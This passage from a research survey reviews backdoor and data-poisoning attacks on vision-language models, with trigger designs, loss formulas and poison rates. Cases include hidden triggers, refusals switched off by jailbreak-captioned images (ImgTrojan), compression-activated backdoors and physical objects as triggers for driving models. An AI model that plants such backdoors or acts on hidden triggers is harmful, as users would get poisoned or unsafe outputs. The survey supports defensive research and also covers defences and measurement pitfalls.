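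A plausible reason is that the word reaches the language model as the same tokens every time, while the encoder mixes the patch with the rest of the picture, so the word is quicker to learn. Once the word predicts the refusal almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero and further training does little to teach the model the patch as well. In the benchmark's longer runs, the two-part trigger reached nearly 100% on most goals after one pass, while the patch alone stayed near zero through all five passes.

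*BackdoorVLM* then added examples that paired only one half of the trigger with the normal answer, to keep the word alone from triggering the refusal. With the noise patch, LLaVA-1.5 still gave the refusal 79.1% of the time for the word alone and 81.7% for both halves. With VL-Trojan's optimised patch and text string, the rates were 9.3% for the text alone and 98.8% for both.

The benchmark presents these results as further evidence that text dominates, because the image half alone still has no effect. But a trigger that needs both halves should also fail when only the image is present. The large gap for VL-Trojan suggests that the model had learned to require the patch. The noise patch showed the same pattern on Qwen2.5-VL, with rates of 9.8% and 93.6%, so optimising the patch isn't always necessary. The patch's position may also matter, since VL-Trojan's patch stayed in one corner while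 the noise patch's position varied.

### Which parts of the model can carry a backdoor

In the benchmark's tests that froze different parts of the model, described earlier, adding a sentence was slightly harder than forcing a refusal. It succeeded 86.8% of the time when only the encoder was trained and 91.6% when only the language model was trained. VL-Trojan shows that training only the layers between them is also enough to implant a backdoor.

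Training more parts of a model can weaken a backdoor. When *BackdoorVLM* extended LoRA from the language model and connector to the encoder, the share of cars that the model called bananas when the trigger was present fell from 82.3% to 21.1%, and it called 12.8% of cars bananas without the trigger. The refusal backdoor still worked 100.0% of the time, so success on one goal doesn't reliably predict success on another.

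### What control of training adds

An attacker who trains and publishes the model can also choose the loss function. In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) chose one to make the poisoned answers more natural. They wanted BLIP-2, a model that captions images and answers questions about them, to insert a chosen word, sentence or web address into an otherwise accurate caption whenever the image contained a 20-by-20 patch.

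The ordinary loss did this badly. The attacker places the inserted text at random positions in the training captions, which interrupts normal sentences, and the model began to repeat the text or write nonsense such as "eating a spoon". Lyu and colleagues therefore added a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SP} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(\bar e_i, e_i)$$

For each of the N tokens, e is the embedding of the correct token and ē is the embedding that the model predicts. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the exact token. The added loss is lower when the prediction is close in meaning to the correct token, so if the correct word is "puppy", a prediction near "dog" gets a smaller penalty than one near "spoon". This helps the model keep describing the picture while it learns to insert the text. The attack needs little compute because the training changes only BLIP-2's connector.

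*TrojVLM* assumes that the attacker has all the training data. VLOOD, a later attack by the same group, removes this requirement by using data unlike the model's original training set (Lyu, 2025, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*). An attacker could therefore download a public model, add a backdoor with whatever data is available and republish it.

BadToken can replace particular words in an answer or add new ones. It trains every part of the model with LoRA and uses separate losses for the backdoor and for normal performance. Another loss keeps the image features close to those of a clean copy of the model. In *BackdoorVLM*'s re-test, these extra losses didn't help. BadToken produced the refusal 99.9% of the time and scored 65.6 on question answering, compared with 100.0% and 72.4 for ordinary LoRA training. The re-test kept BadToken's original loss weights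 but changed most of the other settings, so better tuning might have raised its question-answering score.

An attacker who controls training therefore mainly gains a more natural poisoned answer and a direct way to distribute the model. The success rate may not be higher, since simple text triggers already reach 100% by poisoning the data alone.

### Several triggers in one model

An attacker may want one trigger to make the model name Joe Biden and another to make it name Elon Musk. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that image triggers that work well alone often interfere with one another. On LLaVA-1.5, a wave pattern used as the only trigger succeeded 93.0% of the time. With four versions of the pattern for four targets, the model almost always detected a trigger but chose among the targets at little better than chance, giving the right one 27.9% of the time and one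 of the other three 69.4% of the time.

The method designs all the triggers together, using only the vision encoder. Each trigger is a faint change to the whole image that shifts pixel values by at most 24 out of 255. The search treats the task as classification, with one class for clean images and one for each trigger. It pulls the features of images with the same trigger toward a common centre and pushes the classes apart. The features don't have to resemble those of Biden or Musk, because fine-tuning can attach any text to a distinct cluster.

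The table shows the results for four targets on the Flickr30K photographs:

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5: right target | LLaVA-1.5: wrong target | Qwen2.5-VL: right target | Qwen2.5-VL: wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended patterns | 92.4% | 7.4% | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| VL-Trojan | 92.2% | 7.7% | 40.8% | 46.2% |
| MTAttack | 98.1% | 1.9% | 95.6% | 4.3% |

With eight targets, MTAttack still made LLaVA-1.5 give the right one 96.8% of the time. The same triggers worked when Wang and colleagues paired them with road signs or website links instead of people, so an attacker can design the triggers first and choose the false answers later.

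The attack needs many poisoned images. The tests with several targets use 800 per trigger, or 3,200 for four targets. Results for the comparison attacks also varied widely. With a single target on Qwen2.5-VL, VL-Trojan succeeded 4.0% of the time on Flickr30K and 99.5% on COCO, another set of photographs. Differences between methods may therefore depend heavily on the dataset.

*MTAttack* also reports a 98.67% success rate for Shadowcast on LLaVA-1.5 with one target, while *BackdoorVLM* reports zero, so the independent results on that model are mixed. *MTAttack* gives few details about the concepts or the clean data, so its result doesn't explain why Shadowcast failed in *BackdoorVLM*'s test.

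### Models that write text and generate images

Some newer models produce text and images as one sequence of tokens, so a generated image becomes part of the input for the text that follows. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make a poisoned image trigger a poisoned caption. In one example, a user requests an image with a prompt containing the word "smart". The model adds a fictional brand's pear logo to the image, then writes text that promotes the brand.

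In the data-only version, the attacker creates two kinds of training pairs, one linking a prompt that contains the trigger to an image that shows the logo, and another linking that image to the promotional text. The model learns each step separately and performs both when a user supplies the trigger. Because the triggers are common words, users can activate the backdoor without knowing it.

When poisons made up 1% of the training data, both the image and the text contained the attacker's content in an average of 63.1% of attempts on Janus-Pro and about 45% on another model, LIQUID. Results varied widely between targets. On Janus-Pro, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time with a rainbow flag but only 20.3% with the pear logo.

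Braun and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training. A frozen copy of the model receives a prompt that explicitly names the target, and the attacker trains the model to match the copy's token probabilities when its own prompt contains only the trigger. The attacker therefore doesn't need poisoned images from another source. The rainbow flag was the only target tested in both versions of the attack. Controlling training raised its success rate from 48.4% to 57.8% on LIQUID but lowered it from 90.3% to 35.0% on Janus-Pro.

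When the researchers trained the models to connect the trigger word directly with the promotional text, rather than through the intermediate image, the data-only attack with the flag succeeded only 14.8% of the time on LIQUID and 22.7% on Janus-Pro. They suggest that generating an image first weakens the trigger word's influence on the text that follows.

This dependence also gives developers a defence. They can train on each pair in either direction, text to image or image to text, with equal probability. Training then pairs the poisoned image with the user's original prompt as well as the promotional text, and the two texts compete. On LIQUID, this reduced the attack's success rate with one target, an anarchy symbol, from 57.2% to 2.4%. The defence breaks the connection between image and text, but the trigger may still produce the poisoned image. It also offers no protection when the attacker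 trains and publishes the model.

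## Triggers that leave no visible mark

A patch or a strange word can expose a backdoor to a reviewer who checks the training data, and later to anyone who sees the input that activates it. Attackers can avoid the patch by hiding the trigger inside a natural-looking image or by using something that belongs in the scene. Most of these methods hide the backdoor at only one of these stages, and several require the attacker to control training.

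### Natural-looking images with trigger features

*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to make models call people dogs whenever a photograph contains a certain noise pattern. The usual method is to add the pattern to photographs of people and caption them as dogs, but a reviewer would notice the false captions. CBV keeps every caption true, so the attacker needs images that match their captions but have features like those of an image with the pattern.

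The attacker first computes one noise pattern that weakens CLIP's match between pictures and captions across many photographs. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, then makes the poisons. The attacker adds noise to a clean photograph and adjusts each step of its removal:

$$s'(x_t) = s(x_t) + \lambda_I \nabla S\big(\phi(\tilde x_t), \phi(x_{trig})\big) + \lambda_T \nabla S\big(\phi(\tilde x_t), \psi(y_{trig})\big)$$

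Here s is the diffusion model's usual direction toward a realistic picture, and x̃_t is its current estimate of the finished picture. φ and ψ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and S is cosine similarity. The added terms move the picture's features toward those of x_trig, an image with the noise pattern, and y_trig, its description. The attacker keeps the new pixels only in the region that most affects an image classifier, because people notice noise more easily in plain backgrounds.

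With 5% of the training data poisoned, CBV succeeded between 84% and 88% of the time in captioning tests on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. Older clean-label attacks, designed for classifiers, stayed below 15%, while four attacks with false captions and visible triggers reached 88% to 95%. CBV's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell to 60% when 2% of the data was poisoned.

The attacker only contributes data and needs no access to the victim model. Images made with CLIP worked about equally well on all four models, which is surprising because Jian and Yang's poisons lost much of their effect when transferred between models. CBV may transfer better because it doesn't cap the change to each pixel value. Its poisons had an average structural similarity of 0.71 to the originals, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for Jian and Yang's.

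Guo and colleagues argue that a poisoned image should look natural, even if it differs from the original. They offer example images as evidence that theirs look natural, but they did not test them on human reviewers. Someone also has to add the noise pattern to a photograph to activate the backdoor.

### Questions that contradict the picture

*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun et al., 2025) presents BadSem, an attack whose trigger is a mismatch between the question and the image. In one example, a photograph shows a cat in a green tie. The poisoned model correctly answers "green" when asked about the cat's tie, but outputs "Bomb" when the question has "dog" instead of "cat".

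To make the poisons, the attacker changes a colour or object in either the question or the picture, then pairs the mismatched question and picture with a chosen answer. The attacker checks each mismatch with three vision-language models and keeps it if at least two classify the named colour or object as absent from the picture. The attacker doesn't need to control training. A word such as "dog" also appears in clean questions about real dogs, so the model being trained can't rely on the word alone and has to compare the question with the picture.

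There is good evidence that models learn to compare the picture with the question. After training on pictures with replaced objects, they also gave the attacker's answer at least 93% of the time when the picture was unedited and only the question was wrong, so they weren't just detecting traces of image editing. But they didn't learn a general test for contradictions. Models trained on colour mismatches gave the attacker's answer to at most 21% of object mismatches, and the attack transferred no better from object mismatches to colour mismatches.

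Zhong and colleagues report success rates of 91% to 100% on LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision when 250 poisoned examples are mixed with 5,000 clean ones. These rates overstate how often a single mismatch works, because a test example counts as a success if any one of several mismatches works. If each of five mismatches worked half the time, independently of the others, the success rate would be 97%.

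The backdoor can also activate when a question matches its picture. After training on 100 poisoned examples made by recolouring objects, LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's answer to 6.8% of such questions about colour. Adding more correct examples about colour reduced these errors, but it requires the attacker to contribute more data.

BadSem's trigger is harder to notice than its poisoned training data. A user can activate the trigger by mistake, for instance by calling a bus a car, and would see no strange pattern in the input. But the training data contains questions that don't match their images, and it repeats the same irrelevant answer many times. Li and colleagues use this kind of repetition as one of the signs for filtering out poisoned data.

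### Ordinary objects as triggers

An attacker can also use an object that users will photograph anyway as the trigger. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) made models insert a fixed phrase into captions whenever a photograph clearly showed a chosen concept, such as a dog. A small classifier scores how strongly each training image shows the concept. The attacker adds the phrase to the captions of the highest-scoring 1% and leaves the images unchanged.

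This trigger is harder to learn than a patch because images just below the cutoff may also show dogs but have normal captions, which weakens the association. The attacker compensates by multiplying the loss on poisoned examples by a factor γ. This requires control of training. On LLaVA-1.5 with the Flickr8k photographs, the attack's success rate was 0% when γ was 1, 33% when it was 10, 67% when it was 100 and 100% when it was 1,000.

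These success rates come from few images. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 30 of 1,000 test images pass the cutoff, so each would account for more than three percentage points. The attack also made ordinary captions worse. LLaVA-1.5's captioning score on COCO photographs fell from 137.8 to 118.0, whereas an attack using a visible blended pattern lowered it only to 136.8.

BadMLLM, the shadow-activated backdoor described earlier, also uses ordinary objects as triggers, but it adds its content to conversational answers rather than captions.

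Shen and colleagues' second attack doesn't need poisoned examples of its target. To stop a model from recognizing cats, the attacker adds a layer whose units represent named concepts, such as parts of an animal. The attacker trains the model to suppress the 20 concepts most closely linked to the word "cat", while keeping the normal output layer in agreement with the added one, and then removes the added layer. On COCO, the attacked LLaVA-1.5 left out the cat in 98.9% of the photographs where a clean model mentioned one, often naming another animal instead. The rate was only 34.1% after training on the much smaller Flickr8k set.

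### Correct objects in the wrong roles

*TokenSwap* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary visible patch as the trigger but makes the backdoor hard to notice in the model's answer. When the patch appears, the model names the right objects but swaps their roles, so "a man chases a dog" becomes "a dog chases a man". The sentence is grammatical and mentions everything in the picture, so it would pass a quick check for missing or unrelated objects.

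The attacker selects training answers with a subject and a direct object, swaps the two words and adds the patch to the images. The original, unpatched examples stay in the training set with their correct answers. CLIP-style encoders represent the objects in a scene better than the relations between them. This helps the attack because the features give the language model only weak evidence against the swapped sentence.

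The language model still strongly prefers the normal word order, and only two words in each answer are wrong. The attacker therefore gives each swapped word a weight of

$$w = 1 + \alpha(1-p)^{\beta}$$

where p is the probability that the model currently assigns to the word, and α and β are constants. If α is 4 and β is 1, a swapped word with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 4.6, which falls to 1.4 once its probability reaches 0.9. The attacker needs control of training to apply these weights.

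The swap also helps the attack evade detectors that look for unusual confidence. A model trained to repeat one fixed phrase predicts each word in it with near-total confidence. TokenSwap requires different words for each picture, so the model's confidence looks more normal. Zhang, Tao and colleagues report high success rates on several models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

### Patterns in an image's frequencies

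A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which gives its position. *FreqDoor*, by Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), keeps the phases of the clean image, because they preserve most of the visible structure. It changes the amplitudes in selected frequencies:

$$\tilde A = (1-\alpha)A_c + \alpha A_s$$

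A_c is the clean image's amplitude, A_s is the amplitude of a second image chosen by the attacker, and α is the share taken from the second image, normally 15%. An inverse transform turns the result back into an image. The change spreads over the whole image, so there is no patch to find.

The attacker trains the connector on these images and on answers that contain an inserted phrase. Poisoned examples make up 40% of the training data, far more than an outside contributor could usually supply. An extra loss, similar to the one in *TrojVLM*, keeps the rest of the answer relevant. On Flickr8k, the attack succeeded over 98% of the time on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and a Qwen-based version of LLaVA. On COCO it succeeded 89.3% of the time on BLIP-2 but only 54.5% on the LLaVA model.

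Fainter triggers worked less often. Prodhan and colleagues varied the trigger's strength at test time without retraining. InstructBLIP gave the attacker's phrase 84.4% of the time at the normal strength, but 31.6% when the second image supplied only 5% of the amplitude. Restricting the trigger to fine detail made the pictures almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.997, but the attack succeeded only 3.2% of the time.

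The claim that the trigger is imperceptible is based on similarity scores, and no human reviewers were asked to look for it. At the normal strength, the reported error corresponds to a typical change of about 10 out of 255 in each pixel value, which is more than the maximum of 8 in Shadowcast. Gradual changes in brightness may be hard to see even at that size.

### Backdoors that wait for compression

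Some developers reduce the computation a vision-language model needs by discarding image vectors that seem unimportant. LLaVA-1.5 might then process 64 vectors per photograph instead of 576. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents StripWake, a backdoor that activates only when the developer does this. Testing the model without discarding vectors won't reveal the backdoor, even on images that contain the trigger.

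The trigger is noise in scattered cells that make up 5% of the image. Compression tends to keep these cells because they stand out, and discards much of the ordinary scene around them. In one example, the trigger's share of the language model's attention to the image rose from 15% to 59% after compression to 64 vectors.

The attacker trains the connector on four versions of each poisoned image: with and without the noise, each compressed and uncompressed. The desired response is the attacker's sentence only for the compressed version with noise. In an experiment that left out compressed images without noise, the model learned to give the sentence after any compression. The attacker also varies the compression method at random because they don't know which one the developer will use.

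With 5% of the images poisoned, LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's sentence for 0.26% of triggered COCO images without compression. Under seven compression methods that the attacker had not used in training, the rate was between 92.6% and 99.8%. The attack also worked on Qwen3-VL, which few backdoor studies have tested:

| Model | No compression | Compression before the language model | Compression inside the language model |
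|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.26% | 81.1% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.13% | 95.1% | 98.1% |

Each compression figure is an average over two methods. The hidden behaviour slightly reduced accuracy. On the VQAv2 question-answering test, the uncompressed LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3%, compared with about 76% for models with ordinary backdoors.

The noise itself may be easy to see. It can change a pixel value by up to 38%, so a value of 200 could change by 75. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested whether the behaviour stays hidden, but reported no similarity scores or human ratings for the altered images.

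### How much the stealth costs

The table gives the main results for five of these attacks:

| Attack | Does the training text match the image? | What activates it | Poison rate | Success rate | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBV | Yes | Someone adds a noise pattern to the image | 5% | 84–88% | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL |
| BadSem | No | The user's question contradicts the image | 5% of the clean examples | 91–100% if any of several mismatches may work | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision |
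| Concept trigger | Yes, apart from an added phrase | The user photographs the chosen object | 1% | 82–100% | LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 |
| FreqDoor | Yes, apart from an added phrase | Someone changes the image's frequencies | 40% | 55–99.8% | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, a Qwen-based LLaVA |
| StripWake | No | Someone adds noise, and the developer compresses the image vectors | 5% | 81–99.8% | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL |

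Only CBV and BadSem work when the attacker doesn't control training, so they are the most relevant to a developer who trains on outside data. CBV is harder to spot in a dataset, but a user's unaltered photograph can trigger BadSem. The other three attacks matter more to someone who downloads a finished model, because its publisher can use a high poison rate or a special loss.

Similarity scores can't show which attack is the stealthiest, because they compare an altered image with its original, while a reviewer usually sees only one image and its text. The scores also ignore the text, so an untouched photograph would get a perfect score even if its caption contained an obviously strange phrase. A better test would mix poisoned examples with clean ones and ask people to find the poisoned ones, without telling them what kind of change to expect.

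## Poisoned image–caption pairs that switch off refusals

An ordinary, unaltered photograph can serve as a trigger. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) replaced the captions of a few photographs with jailbreak texts that people share online. A model trained on these pairs is much more likely to comply with a harmful request that comes with one of the photographs. Only those exact photographs trigger the backdoor, so its user is the attacker or someone the attacker has told about it.

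This attack is harder to measure than one that makes the model give a false name or insert a phrase, because fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals. A poisoned model that complies with harmful requests might have complied without the poison.

### How a caption becomes an instruction

A poisoned example contains a photograph, a request to describe it, and the jailbreak text as the desired response. Training on such examples makes the model more likely to produce that text when asked to describe the photograph. The attacker later uploads the same photograph and asks for a description. The model writes the jailbreak text, which stays in the conversation, and the attacker then sends a harmful request. The language model processes the request together with the jailbreak text, much as if the attacker had typed both. A filter that searches users' messages for known jailbreak texts won't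 find this one, because the model wrote it.

The attacker only contributes data, in the form of dirty-label poisons that would be obvious to anyone who read the captions.

Two results support this explanation. Sending the photograph and the harmful request together, without first asking for a description, lowered the best success rate from 83.5% to 20.3%. The photograph also worked about as well as typing the text into the same poisoned model. For a text that asks the model to play a character with the opposite of its usual behaviour, the success rates were 83.5% with the photograph and 81.2% with the typed text. For a text that frames the answer as fiction, they were 28.1% and 22.4%.

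Tao and colleagues draw a different conclusion because they compare the photograph with text typed into an unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5. The role-play text succeeded only 48.6% of the time in that model, so they suggest that the image exploits some interaction between vision and language. The comparison within one model points to a simpler cause: training on the role-play text made the model more responsive to it, however it enters the conversation.

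### One image in about 10,000

The training set had 9,198 photographs with detailed descriptions. Tao and colleagues replaced between 1 and 92 of the descriptions, for a poison rate of about 0.01% to 1%. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, keeping the vision encoder frozen. The paper's list of datasets gives the poison rates as fractions but adds a percent sign, which makes them look a hundred times smaller.

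ChatGPT judged whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers repeated the test with Llama Guard, an open model that classifies unsafe content:

| Poisoned images | Role-play text, ChatGPT | Role-play text, Llama Guard | Fiction text, ChatGPT | Fiction text, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% | 23.0% |
| 9 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
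| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers 21.6% of the time according to ChatGPT and 0.9% according to Llama Guard. A single image with the role-play text had a large effect on both rates. The rate measured by ChatGPT was highest with 92 images, but the rate measured by Llama Guard fell steadily as the number of poisons grew. The choice of text mattered more than the number of images.

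One example can be enough because the attacker reuses the training photograph, so the model doesn't have to generalize to new pictures as it does in Shadowcast. The success rates may be somewhat inflated, since Tao and colleagues kept only harmful requests that had worked with at least one existing jailbreak on an unpoisoned model.

### Normal captions and a similarity filter

The poisoned models described other photographs normally. Tao and colleagues compared the models' captions with reference descriptions using BLEU and CIDEr, two measures of overlapping wording. The model with 92 role-play poisons scored 6.77 on BLEU and 7.13 on CIDEr, compared with 6.81 and 6.91 for a model trained on the same photographs without poisons. The two models also had similar accuracy on 1,000 questions about images, at 44.6% and 43.9%.

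Developers often remove image–caption pairs whose CLIP features are too dissimilar. Tao and colleagues report that 78% of their poisoned pairs passed such a filter at the common threshold of 0.3, but these pairs used a modified version of the poison, in which the photograph's true caption followed the jailbreak text. Models trained on this version complied only 17.1% of the time with the role-play text and 3.7% with the fiction text. The pairs that reached 83.5% had no true caption, so the filter result doesn't apply to them. Putting the true caption first raised the success rate to 48.6% for the role-play text, so an attacker might find a compromise between compliance and passing the filter. The filter test didn't cover that order, however.

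### Where the effect forms

To find out which parts of the model hold the association, the researchers trained one part at a time on the data with 92 poisons:

| Part trained | Role-play text | Fiction text |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| First four layers of the language model | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Middle four layers | 65.2% | 62.7% |
| Last four layers | 44.9% | 31.6% |
| Connector and whole language model | 83.5% | 28.1% |

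Training the connector alone had almost no effect, since an unpoisoned model also complies about 9% to 22% of the time. This makes sense because the connector changes only the vectors that represent the photograph, and the language model has to produce a long, specific text from them. With the fiction text, training only the middle layers worked better than training the whole language model.

A backdoor that doesn't require the model to recite anything can form in either the vision encoder or the language model. *BackdoorVLM* poisoned about 5% of LLaVA-1.5's training data so that the model would comply with harmful requests whenever an image contained a small patch. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, whether only the vision encoder or only the language model was trained.

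### A model that looks safer after poisoning

The benchmark also tested a simplified version of ImgTrojan. It used one whole photograph as the trigger and paired it directly with compliant answers to harmful requests, so the model didn't have to write out a jailbreak text first. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, at a poison rate of about 1%:

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5: absent | LLaVA-1.5: present | Qwen2.5-VL: absent | Qwen2.5-VL: present |
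|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 35.6% | – | 7.5% | – |
| Whole photograph | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 0.0% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 69.0% |
| Small noise patch | 26.1% | 32.3% | 15.4% | 37.2% |

The fine-tuning data makes LLaVA-1.5 safer except against users who have the photograph. A developer who tested the model without the photograph would see compliance fall from 35.6% before fine-tuning to zero afterward, and might conclude that the new data had made the model safer in general.

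The improvement comes from the way the benchmark builds its data. For each harmful request, the training set contains a compliant answer with the trigger and a refusal without it. These examples contradict each other unless the model can detect the trigger, in which case it can fit both by complying only when the trigger is present. A model that learns the backdoor better therefore looks safer in ordinary tests, where the trigger is absent. When the trigger is a small patch, which the model mostly fails to detect, it complies about a third of the time or less whether the patch is there or not. With five times as many poisons, LLaVA-1.5 learned the patch, and compliance without it dropped to 0.3%.

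An attacker who only contributes data could use the same method, because refusals of harmful requests look like a useful safety contribution. But the attack doesn't need refusals in the poisoned data, and Tao and colleagues used none.

These figures are based on how answers begin, not how harmful they are. In the training data, all compliant answers start with one fixed phrase and all refusals with another, and the benchmark scores answers by looking for those phrases. An answer that starts with the compliant phrase but gives nothing useful would therefore count as a success. The scores from before fine-tuning are even less reliable because the original models had never learned to use those phrases.

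### Refusals lost through harmless training

A vision-language model usually gets its refusals from its language model, and visual instruction tuning can weaken them even when the data hasn't been poisoned. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, a language model with extensive safety training, on LLaVA's data after removing every example that automatic filters flagged as unsafe. Harmful answers on text-only tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and the new model gave harmful answers on 96.2% of tests with images. Part of the change was a loss of excessive caution, as refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 68.0% to 19.6%.

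*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Fine-tuning the model on 205,000 general-purpose examples of images with questions and answers raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from 0.38% (2 of 520) to 45.38% (236 of 520). The count includes any answer without a refusal phrase, even a useless one, so it probably overstates the number of harmful answers. Training for step-by-step reasoning seems to have a similar effect. *SafeMLRM* (2025) found that multimodal reasoning models had jailbreak rates 37.44% higher than the models they came from, and *Think in Safety* (2025) found an average increase of about 11.53% on its own jailbreak tests.

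Visual instruction tuning likely weakens refusals because its data contains almost none, so the model learns to answer every question about an image. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, tested this by replacing the answers to 2,000 harmless questions about medical images with plain refusals and mixing these with 5,000 ordinary examples. After training on this mixture, LLaVA-1.5's compliance with harmful requests written inside images fell from 100% to 0.2%. It still answered 90.4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 92.0%. None of the added examples concerned anything harmful, so the model must already have been able to recognize harmful requests. The paper describes the model's safety training as "obscured" rather than lost.

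Research on text-only models supports this. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, models refused harmful requests less often, but a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) built for the original model still classified them as harmful. The activations changed mainly at the last token before the answer, and more in models that had lost more of their refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on school math problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful answers did.

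### Telling the two apart

An experiment needs two fine-tuned models to separate a backdoor from a general loss of refusals. Both train on the same clean data, but only one also gets the poisons. The researcher then gives each model the same harmful requests with and without the trigger. If P is the poisoned model's compliance rate, C is the clean model's, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the trigger, the effect of the backdoor is

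$$(P_1 - P_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

Suppose that a model complied with 0.4% of requests before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the clean version complies with 45% whether or not the trigger is present, and the poisoned version complies with 46% without the trigger and 48% with it. The formula gives an attack effect of 2 points. Comparing the poisoned model with the original would give almost 48 points, but most of that increase comes from harmless training.

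The two main studies each provide part of this comparison. *BackdoorVLM* tests its poisoned models with and without the trigger, and a general loss of refusals can't explain the gap of almost 100 points. But, as with its clean-task scores, the only baseline is the model before fine-tuning, so the study can't isolate the effect of the added refusals. Tao and colleagues trained a clean model, which complied with 8.8% of requests, compared with 21.6% for the original LLaVA-1.5, so harmless training evidently doesn't always weaken refusals. A model trained only on descriptions may tend to describe the picture instead of answering, which could explain the lower rate. Tao and colleagues' main results don't include the poisoned model's compliance rate when it is shown an ordinary photograph.

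The same problem affects their test of whether the backdoor survives further training. They fine-tuned the models with 92 poisons on 10,000 clean examples from LLaVA's instruction data:

| Jailbreak text | How the attacker uses the photograph | Before clean training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Asks for a description first | 83.5% | 20.3% |
| Role-play | Sends the request at once | 20.3% | 18.9% |
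| Fiction | Asks for a description first | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Fiction | Sends the request at once | 0.4% | 28.4% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that the attack persists in three of the four settings. Yet both role-play rates ended slightly below the original model's 21.6%, so clean training seems to have removed the strongest version of the attack. The increases with the fiction text may have little to do with the poison. Tao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning made the model more conversational and less likely to refuse, which would also happen to a model that had never seen a poisoned example. Giving the clean model the same extra training would have shown whether the poison contributed to the increases.

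Openly harmful training data without a trigger is easier to recognize because the damage shows up in ordinary tests. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 racist answers to questions about faces. On unrelated questions about everyday images, the model's average score for harmful behaviour rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The score on text-only questions was 41.2, so a developer who tested without images would underestimate the damage but could still detect it.

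### Models with stronger refusals

Most of the evidence for ImgTrojan comes from LLaVA-1.5, which has weak refusals to begin with. Tao and colleagues also poisoned Qwen-VL-Chat, whose developers had trained it on human preferences. At a poison rate of 1%, it complied with 30.1% of harmful requests with the fiction text and 23.1% with the role-play text, compared with 11.3% without an attack. They tested only requests for which typing the jailbreak text always worked, so the photograph was less than a third as effective as the text. They suggest that it was less effective because Qwen's chat format marks who wrote each message. A jailbreak text may affect the model less in its own reply than in the user's message.

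The simplified attack in *BackdoorVLM* avoids that obstacle. It succeeded on every request with Qwen2.5-VL, which had complied with only 7.5% of requests before fine-tuning, so stronger initial refusals gave no visible protection. However, *BackdoorVLM* retrained all of the language model's weights, and the Qwen2-VL result suggests that such training could have weakened the refusals even without the poisoned data.

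## Physical objects as triggers in driving and robot models

A person can ignore a harmful answer from a chat assistant, but a car or robot may act on a model's output directly. Some driving systems use a vision-language model to choose the next action and leave steering and speed control to other software. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction straight into movements. Attackers can plant backdoors in both kinds of system, and the trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a balloon or a mug, that someone places in front of the camera.

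An object is a harder trigger to learn than a patch pasted into an image file. The patch can have the same pixels every time, but an object's appearance changes with angle, lighting and distance. A football that is 60 pixels wide at 10 metres is 20 pixels wide at 30 metres and covers a ninth of the area. In LLaVA-1.5's image grid of 14-pixel cells, the football's width falls from about four cells to one and a half. The training data therefore has to show the object in many settings.

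The attacker's goal is also harder to reach when it requires many movements, because the model has to predict each one from a new camera image. Suppose a robot has to approach a cup, grasp it, lift it, release it and leave it standing on a plate. If it completes each of these five stages 90% of the time, it finishes the sequence only 59% of the time. Making the robot fail is easier, because only one stage has to go wrong.

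### A driving model that accelerates toward a balloon

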